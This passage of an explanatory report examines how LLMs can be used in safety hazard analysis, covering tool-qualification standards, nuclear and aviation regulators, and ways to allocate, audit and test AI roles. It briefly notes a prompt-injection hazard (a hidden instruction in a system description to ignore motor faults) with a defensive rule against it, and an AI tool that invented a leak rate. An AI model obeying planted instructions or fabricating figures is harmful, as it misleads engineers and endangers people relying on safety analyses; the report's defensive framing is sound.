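| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Needed, by stricter methods |

The company could claim high confidence in detecting errors because engineers will read every row of the draft. That would put the LLM at TCL1, so it would need no qualification. The company could even argue that the rules don't apply, since they cover tools whose relevant output nobody examines or verifies.

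An assessor could reply that a reviewer reading the rows may notice a wrong severity score but won't notice the missing connector failure, and that people who check a machine's output often overlook omissions. That assessor would therefore classify the same LLM as TCL3. For a TCL3 tool at integrity level D, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

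Validating an LLM for this job would be very hard. The engineers would have to show that it lists the relevant failures, but they have no complete list to check its output against. Their evidence would also apply only to the version they tested, which the supplier may replace within months. So the company needs either no evidence about the LLM or evidence that it probably can't produce, depending on one judgement about human review.

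High confidence in detection is easier to justify if the team writes its own FMEA and compares it with the LLM's, because Part 8 lets engineers count redundant tasks as well as later checks. The comparison will catch the missing connector failure as long as one team member thought of it. Independent parallel analysis can therefore justify a lower tool confidence level than AI-first review with the same LLM. Using the LLM to renumber the table's rows also qualifies for TCL1, because a program can check the result.

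IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classifies tools by their effect on the code that runs in the product. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to that code. A T2 tool, such as a program that measures test coverage, can fail to reveal a fault in the code but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the code. The requirements become stricter from T1 to T3.

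An LLM that drafts the care robot's FMEA would probably count as T1, because the standard's examples of that class include tools that support requirements and design without generating code. On the usual reading, the engineers would need evidence about their compiler but not about the LLM, even if it left out the hazard of the patient letting go of the handles. This is a serious weakness if fatal mistakes mostly come from overlooked hazards, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue. Someone could object to the T1 classification on the grounds that a missing hazard leads to a missing requirement, and so indirectly to faulty code.

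In aviation, DO-330 describes how to qualify tools used in developing airborne software. A tool must be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. There are five levels of qualification, and the level required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is. A tool that can insert an error into the most critical software must meet the most demanding level, while one that can only fail to detect an error usually has to meet the least demanding. Most of an aircraft's hazard analysis takes place before software development, so DO-330 doesn't directly cover an LLM that drafts the analysis. A company that borrowed the method anyway would again have to decide whether reading a draft counts as verifying it.

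iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* presents an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, which also uses the classes T1 to T3. The amendment adds no new technical requirements. It notes that tools in any of the three classes can include AI, and clarifies that a table of techniques that lists AI is about software running on the railway and does not directly apply to support tools. Under the draft, users of cloud-based tools should record the versions of any models and data the tools depend on, and consider keeping local copies so that they can reproduce results later. National members had until 26 June to comment, and publication is planned for April 2027.

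Recording model versions is sensible, and any company could start now. It would help the parking brake's engineers identify which model wrote a faulty FMEA, but it would not reveal that the FMEA had left out a failure.

### Qualifying the workflow

ISO/IEC TS 22440, an international specification now in preparation, deals with AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard against a system's AI, and the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. The first two concern AI in the finished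 product, so the third is the one relevant to safety analysis.

Siddique cites an annex on AI-based software tools from a 2026 committee draft of Part 1. Part 3, which gives examples, is also a committee draft, and ISO/IEC's comment period on it closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can still change considerably, so the annex is not yet a settled requirement. Even once published, a technical specification has a lower status than a full international standard.

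Siddique expects the annex to fall short. As he describes it, the annex treats an AI's output as correct or incorrect and deals with whether people can catch the errors. That doesn't cover the competence shadow, which can occur even if every row is correct. He also objects that current frameworks assume a single workflow, in which AI generates and people review. His reference list gives Part 1 a different title from DIN's, which is a small reason to check his account against the draft.

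He proposes qualifying the whole workflow instead of the tool. An assessor examining the care robot's analysis would ask which arrangement governed each activity, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and whether each safety claim came from a person or the AI. The assessor could not determine this from the finished table alone.

The proposal corrects a fault in the existing schemes, since the parking-brake example shows that the result depends on the people around the tool. Assessors could already ask how the work is arranged and where claims came from, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the AI is good enough. Siddique would have them use the threshold from his model, although that threshold is miscalculated and rests on assumed numbers. Until researchers measure the real values, a workflow could pass because its paperwork describes a good arrangement, even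 if the analysts opened the AI's draft at the start.

### What the NRC has said

US nuclear regulations don't make an exception for text written by AI. Applicants have long had to give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. An applicant that filed a made-up leak rate, like the one the Idaho tool generated, could not excuse the error by saying that software had written the figure.

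Beyond such general rules, the NRC has mostly made statements of intent. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said at its AI workshop in September 2026 that when applicants and licensees use AI, the agency needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail", rather than decide whether AI is good or bad. She also said the agency was still evaluating where its regulatory approaches may need to change.

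Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (February 2025) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already considering a single guide on AI for its officials and licence applicants. Dennis, an NRC official, said that existing regulations were fairly flexible but that verifying qualities such as explainability was harder. NRC slides describe a review by a contractor, SwRI, that identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps where companies may use AI. SwRI recommended general guides on shared problems, including software development with AI. Regulatory guides describe acceptable ways of meeting the rules but are not binding, so applicants could still propose another method if the NRC issued a new guide.

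The nuclear industry expects many of its uses of AI to need no NRC approval. In slides from September 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), a trade association, saw large value in such uses. It expected the first submissions involving AI to concern image and pattern recognition. It also wrote that when the industry uses AI, people validate the output and make the decisions. This general description doesn't show whether those people look for hazards the AI missed.

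The NRC is more definite about its own staff. It states in *How We Are Using AI*, last reviewed in January 2026, that it does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation. Two of the four entries listed there were in use: Microsoft's Copilot, for routine administrative work, and SimplifAI, a chatbot that answers questions from the agency's own documents. The inventory understates the agency's AI activity because the agency combined many pilot projects into a few lines, as its chief data officer told FedScoop in March (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026).

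This looks like auxiliary-only use, and Carusone's measures of success fit that description. She hopes that inspectors will spend less time on administration and that technical reviewers will find relevant information faster. But the agency's use of AI is also moving closer to the review itself. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a September 2025 talk by a staff member on using AI to review power uprates, which are requests to run a reactor at higher power. The agency now also says in *Super Intelligence* (2026) that the technology helps it strengthen the review of complex licence applications. "Super intelligence" here refers to the same systems as before, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term in its communications.

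A reviewer or analyst who searches with a chatbot can miss relevant documents. If the applicant drafted its analysis with a similar LLM, applicant and reviewer might miss the same problem. The NRC's statement about professional judgement is somewhat reassuring, but it applies to the agency's own staff and doesn't stop an applicant from using AI to draft a hazard analysis.

### Other regulators

In September 2024, the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which the NRC describes as guiding principles to consider when using AI to keep nuclear facilities safe and secure. The NRC is now working with French and German partners to turn such principles into regulatory practice.

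The conditions of a British nuclear site licence are binding, and they require the operator to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Principle FP.4, on operators' understanding of their plant's risks, is guidance for the regulator's inspectors and, like the other principles, is not binding. An operator that used an LLM could still satisfy an inspector on FP.4, but it would struggle to if its engineers couldn't explain the analysis without going back to the LLM.

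American aviation law likewise makes the applicant responsible for the result. A company seeking approval of an aircraft design must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it complies with the requirements and certify that it has done so. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept DO-330 as one way to qualify software tools, but companies may propose others. Both agencies have also published plans and guidance on AI. These mainly concern AI used in aircraft or air traffic management, so a company must infer how they would apply to an LLM that drafts a hazard analysis.

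The UK Health and Safety Executive enforces rules for ordinary workplaces, such as a care home that bought the robot. By law, the home must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its staff and residents, and must appoint competent people to help it meet its safety duties. An LLM could draft the assessment, but it could not be appointed because it is not a person. The home would be responsible if the draft left out a hazard such as its polished floors.

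### Does any rule forbid AI in core analysis?

None of these rules, standards and statements forbids AI in core analysis outright. NSPE's definition of responsible charge comes closest, because a licensed engineer who only reviews a finished AI analysis does not satisfy it. The engineer can still use AI in every part of the core analysis as long as she takes part from the start and makes the decisions herself. A general ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting, like the one the AI Now Institute proposes, would need a new rule.

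A company that restricts AI to auxiliary roles therefore goes beyond what these bodies require. In return, it can show an assessor its engineers' own analysis and avoid the argument over whether reading a draft counts as detection. Its ordinary duties still apply, so if a formatting tool drops a hazard, the company is just as responsible for the incomplete analysis.

The binding rules are better at establishing who is responsible than at making anyone look for missing hazards. An engineer can sign a hazard table, and a company can certify it, without anyone searching beyond the AI's draft. In Case 24-2, the engineer sealed plans that lacked safety features, and the client later noticed the omission.

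## How can an organisation draw, check and revise the line?

No rule requires an organisation to look for the hazards that an AI draft leaves out, so it has to build that search into its own process. It can list the activities in the analysis, decide what role, if any, AI will have in each, set the number of human hours, record the source of every finding, and agree beforehand on what would change AI's role.

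### Allocating the care robot's analysis

The list has to separate clerical tasks from the larger activities they belong to. For example, it should list maintaining existing links separately from adding new ones. Siddique expects a single project to involve dozens of distinct activities, and he wants someone to review the division itself. The reviewer should test the list on real rows from an old project, since people often don't notice that a task involves judgement until they do it.

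For each task, the company then asks how much harm an unnoticed error could do and how easily someone could notice it. An allocation for the care robot might look like this:

| Activity | Possible result of an unnoticed error | Ease of checking | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Nobody protects the patient from a missing hazard | Hard, as no complete list exists | Human-first analysis with AI challenge |
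| Searching accident reports | Analysts never learn of a known kind of accident | Hard, as nobody sees the missed reports | Independent parallel searches by people and AI |
| Rating risks | A serious hazard gets weak protection | Hard, as ratings depend on judgement | Auxiliary-only use |
| Maintaining existing links | A hazard loses its link to a safety requirement | Easy, as a program can compare old and new links | Auxiliary-only use |
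| Accepting the remaining risk | The company sells a robot it should have redesigned | Hard, as the decision depends on values as well as facts | No AI |

Hazard identification is high-consequence and hard to check, but an LLM can still help once the analysts have finished. At that stage it can only add to their list, and they can judge each suggestion separately. A suggested rating is more dangerous because it can replace a correct human one.

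Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk takes a few people a few hours, so AI would save little time. A ban on AI at this step should also cover summaries of the remaining risks, because an AI-written summary can omit conditions such as the patient's one-handed grip.

The company should fix the minimum human hours before anyone sees AI output. Siddique argues that treating this time as freely negotiable is a safety-critical decision, and says his model gives the minimum. With his example values, however, a reviewer of an AI draft would need about four times the normal hours to match people working alone, and his formula allows only for reductions. The company's own records are a better guide. If the core analysis of similar robots took about 240 hours, the plan can reserve 240 hours and require whoever accepts the remaining risk to give a written reason before anyone cuts them. This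 prevents a manager from quietly cutting the hours because the LLM was fast, though it doesn't ensure that analysts use them well.

Finally, each row of the hazard table should state whether the hazard came from the analysts, the AI, or an earlier product's list. The analysts should fill this in as they work, because they may not remember it six months later. They should also record which suggestions they rejected and why. A company's lawyers may dislike this, since a patient who slips in socks could find out that the company had considered the hazard and dismissed it. But without the record, the company couldn't show that it had a good reason for dismissing it.

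### Testing reviewers with missing hazards

A company can measure how well its reviewers notice omissions by removing hazards from a finished analysis. It deletes, say, 20 hazards, along with the causes, links and mitigations that would reveal them, and gives the draft to reviewers who haven't seen the original. If they restore 12, they have found 60% of the omissions, but with so few hazards the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

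In Siddique's example, a reviewer has to find 20 of the 35 hazards missing from an AI draft, or 57%, to match people working alone. A result of 60% is slightly higher, but its interval includes much worse performance, so the company couldn't conclude that AI-first review is good enough. Distinguishing 60% from 57% would take about a thousand removed hazards. But if the reviewers restored only 4 of the 20 removed hazards, the interval would run from about 8 to 42%, entirely below 57%, and the company should stop relying on them to fill gaps in a draft.

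The test probably overstates how well reviewers find missing hazards. Analysts had already found every hazard that the company removed, so the test includes none that people are unable to find. Reviewers will also search harder if they know they are being tested, so the company should announce that tests take place but not when. Knowing which kinds of hazard reviewers miss may be more useful than knowing the percentage. If most of the 8 they missed involve other people in the room, the next review can start with nurses and visitors.

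Someone has to keep track of the altered draft and withdraw it afterwards, or it could end up in a real safety case.

The same method works for clerical tasks. After the LLM has formatted the care robot's table, a colleague can change "the patient falls back onto the seat" to "the patient sits down" in one row and see whether the usual check finds the change.

### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

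Two independent lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. This is the method from ecology that Potts and colleagues used for two hospital teams. Suppose people find 40 hazards for the care robot, AI finds 30 real ones from the description alone, and 24 are on both lists. The AI has found 24 of the people's 40, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the hazards, its 30 imply a total of 50:

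40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The merged list contains 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 hazards, so about 4 remain unfound.

The estimate assumes that a hazard people find is no more likely than any other to be on the AI's list, but both tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose the robot really has 60 hazards. If the two searches were unrelated, they would have about 20 hazards in common, and the formula would correctly give 60. If they instead had 24 in common because both found the obvious hazards, the estimate would fall to 50. The company would then believe that 4 hazards were missing from both lists, when the true number was 14. Both lists may omit a conflict with the night nurse, for example, if the description they started from doesn't mention a nurse.

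Other errors make the estimate too high. If 3 of the AI's 30 hazards are false alarms that nobody removed, the correct figure is 45. Missed matches can inflate the estimate even more. If a program recognised only 16 of the 24 matches for the care robot, the estimate would rise to 75. Matching by shared words missed many matches in the comparison by Tetteh and colleagues, so an analyst has to check the matching.

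Human-first analysis with AI challenge can't supply these numbers, because the LLM is given the human list and avoids repeating it. The company needs a separate run in which the LLM is given only the description. It then has good reason to keep searching if the estimate is large, but little reason to stop just because the estimate is small.

### Parallel analyses in the car industry

Car-industry engineers have started to compare manual and AI-assisted analyses. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool under development at NIT, which carries out safety analyses for automotive products. Manual safety checks before a software release can take weeks, but manufacturers increasingly want to release updates quickly and often.

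The tool can draw up a first list of commands and failure modes from a description of the system's architecture, which leads to AI-first review. It can also look for gaps in a nearly complete analysis, which is a form of AI challenge. A company that approved the tool without distinguishing these uses would approve both arrangements.

NIT is beginning with preliminary studies in which engineers also carry out an independent manual process. This is a sensible design, and if the engineers keep the two lists of hazards separate, they can estimate how many are missing from both. The Embassy of Good Science's *A case study on safety engineers using AI tools* recommends using such parallel analyses for validation and documenting why engineers accept, modify or reject each suggestion. The reasons should be specific enough for a colleague to check, such as "rejected, already covered by row 14" rather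 than "not relevant".

Once the tool seems reliable, managers will want to stop paying for the manual analysis. Bayerl and colleagues report a concern from the NIT case that engineers could become "passive validators", and that companies may later replace them with less qualified people who can't detect subtle errors. A medical case in the same work suggests a compromise. Clinicians read a scan before they see the AI's answer, and where the AI works autonomously, they still do this for 10 to 15% of cases. For a company with four analyses a year, that would be about one manual analysis every two years, too few to learn much from. It could instead analyse one part of every product without AI, such as the care robot's handlebar.

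### Applying STPA to the AI tool

In July 2026, Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own AI tool for hazard analysis. The controllers in their analysis were the LLM, the automatic checks, the comparison between models, the control on exporting reports and the engineer. For each one, they asked when its commands would be unsafe. For example, distributing a report is unsafe while the checks still show errors.

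They identified several other hazards:

- Nobody logs what the tool asked the LLM.
- The model changes between runs without a record.

- Confidential details of a product leave the company.
- Someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis, perhaps with a hidden instruction to ignore motor faults.

They used such hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool. These include logging every call to the LLM, recording the model and its settings, treating the system description as data rather than instructions, and blocking PDF and email reports until the checks pass. An engineer can override the block by giving a written reason. Another 21 rules are instructions to the LLM on how to write the analysis. For example, it must give testable safety constraints and ask the engineer what it has missed.

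To protect confidential information, the log normally stores only a digital fingerprint of each question and answer. The fingerprint can later prove that a text is unchanged, but nobody can read in it what the LLM suggested. This would be a problem for a company that wants to know where its hazards came from, so the care robot's makers should use the tool's option to keep the full text.

Tetteh and colleagues tested the rules with 20 requests they wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as invented citations, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 writing rules raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85, while general principles about being helpful and honest raised it only to 1.05. Adding the eight rules for running the tool made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because they cover things like logs and export controls, which a single answer doesn't involve.

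They also had LLMs analyse the tool, to see whether the same eight rules would emerge. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three. This is weak evidence that an LLM would derive the rules independently, because the instructions for these runs already contained them. A run without any rules in its instructions is more informative. In that run, the GPT pair covered six rules according to a program that counted matching phrases, but only two when GPT-4o judged the same output.

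Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineers scored the LLM's answers. The higher scores therefore show that specific instructions improve those answers by the researchers' own criteria, but not whether the analyses contain more real hazards.

Even so, the care robot's makers could do a useful small version in an afternoon by going through each task they give the LLM. For merging duplicates, the constraint could be that software may flag pairs but only an analyst may merge them.

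### Fraunhofer's checkpoints

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a Fraunhofer workflow in which people check the system description before the LLM proposes hazards. This check is attractive mainly because people are more likely to notice an omission, such as a missing night nurse, in a one-page description than in a 200-row hazard table. The workflow is meant to improve on asking an LLM to list hazards in a single prompt, which tends to produce inconsistently structured answers that are hard to trace to their inputs.

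Fraunhofer's tool also retrieves safety knowledge and adds it to the LLM's instructions. It uses hypothetical document embeddings, in which an LLM writes an imaginary answer and the search looks for real passages with a similar meaning. The search can therefore find a relevant passage that shares few words with the question. But if the imaginary answer leaves out patients with dementia, the search may miss passages about them.

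exida, a functional safety company, presents a similar idea for separating safety-related from other software in old systems. AI agents carry out small steps that people or other tools can verify, and experts make the decisions at "Human Gates". In both designs, the reviewers still start from something AI has prepared. A company that wants human-first analysis can keep the checkpoint but have its analysts write the description themselves.

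### Three questions for an assessor

Siddique proposes that an independent assessor ask which arrangement governed each activity, whether the AI was good enough for it, and where the safety claims came from. He argues that if the AI suggested most of the failure modes and people only edited them, the quality of the analysis depends on the AI's ability rather than the analysts'.

The care robot's makers could use their allocation table to answer the question about arrangements, and the column in their hazard table to answer the one about origins. They have no AI-first review to justify. Some assessors may already expect records like these tables. LHP, an engineering company, writes on its blog that assessors of automotive software processes have started asking who or what generated a document and what evidence supports it.

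A company could fill in the origin column just before the assessment, so the assessor should also ask for evidence that is harder to invent. She could pick ten hazards and ask the analysts how they found each one. She could also ask for the dated hazard list as it stood before anyone gave it to the LLM. Without that list, the company can't show that its analysts identified the hazards before using the LLM.

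### Signs that a restriction is failing

An analyst who is behind schedule may paste the robot's description into a private chatbot and enter the answers as her own. The origin column will then be wrong, but there may be other signs of unrecorded use. She might produce forty rows in an afternoon when she usually writes eight a day, with hazards that would fit almost any robot and no notes or abandoned ideas. An experienced analyst can also work quickly from memory, so her manager should ask her to explain some of the rows before accusing her of anything. Analysts will probably be less tempted to use an LLM secretly if they have a permitted, recorded way to ask one to look for gaps in their work.

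Drift from formatting to content can begin with reasonable requests. An analyst might ask the LLM to align the columns in March, make the wording consistent in April, and fill in blank severity ratings by June. Each request seems only slightly different from the last. Formatting should leave every hazard, cause and rating unchanged, so a program can count the cells that changed, and any change needs an explanation. If the company logs the requests, words such as "suggest", "complete" and "assess" are also a warning sign.

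Approval times can show when people approve work without reading it. Someone who approves 200 rows in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each. Identical reasons for accepting different suggestions are also suspicious. For the medical case, Bayerl and colleagues propose checking how often clinicians override the AI. A low rate could mean that clinicians aren't reading the suggestions or that the suggestions are good. Planted errors can help show which, because someone who is reading should catch some of them. If the company turns approval times into a target, staff will learn to leave the file open while they do something else.

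### Widening or narrowing AI's role

The company should write down its conditions for changing AI's role before the project starts, so that deadlines or the need to justify a purchase don't influence them. For formatting, one condition could be that the LLM never changes the wording of a hazard. Even if it formats 300 rows without changing any wording, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of rows. The company should therefore keep running the comparison program even if it has never found a change. If a changed hazard reaches an approved document, the company should lock the text until it knows why.

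An organisation needs more evidence before it widens AI's role. For example, the company could require parallel trials on several products before the LLM may suggest causes for the care robot's hazards. The LLM would have to find real causes that the analysts had missed, without raising so many false alarms that reviewing them takes longer than another human search.

If the analysts used to find 40 hazards in a robot of this size before consulting the LLM and now find 30, the company should stop using the AI challenge on some projects and check whether the number rises again.

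A new model version is a reason to repeat the checks, and running each check once isn't enough. Tetteh and colleagues ran the same analysis of a drone's landing system three times with different random seeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 72 unsafe control actions every time, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 96 with a standard deviation of about 23. A company that compared single runs could mistake such variation for an improvement in the new version.

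It makes sense to narrow AI's role quickly and widen it slowly, because a missed hazard can injure a patient, while a delay mostly means lost hours. But Thomas and Wagner's warning about unwarranted rejection applies to new restrictions too, so each one should have a review date. Otherwise, one model's mistake in 2026 could still prevent analysts in 2030 from using an LLM for clerical tasks such as numbering tables.
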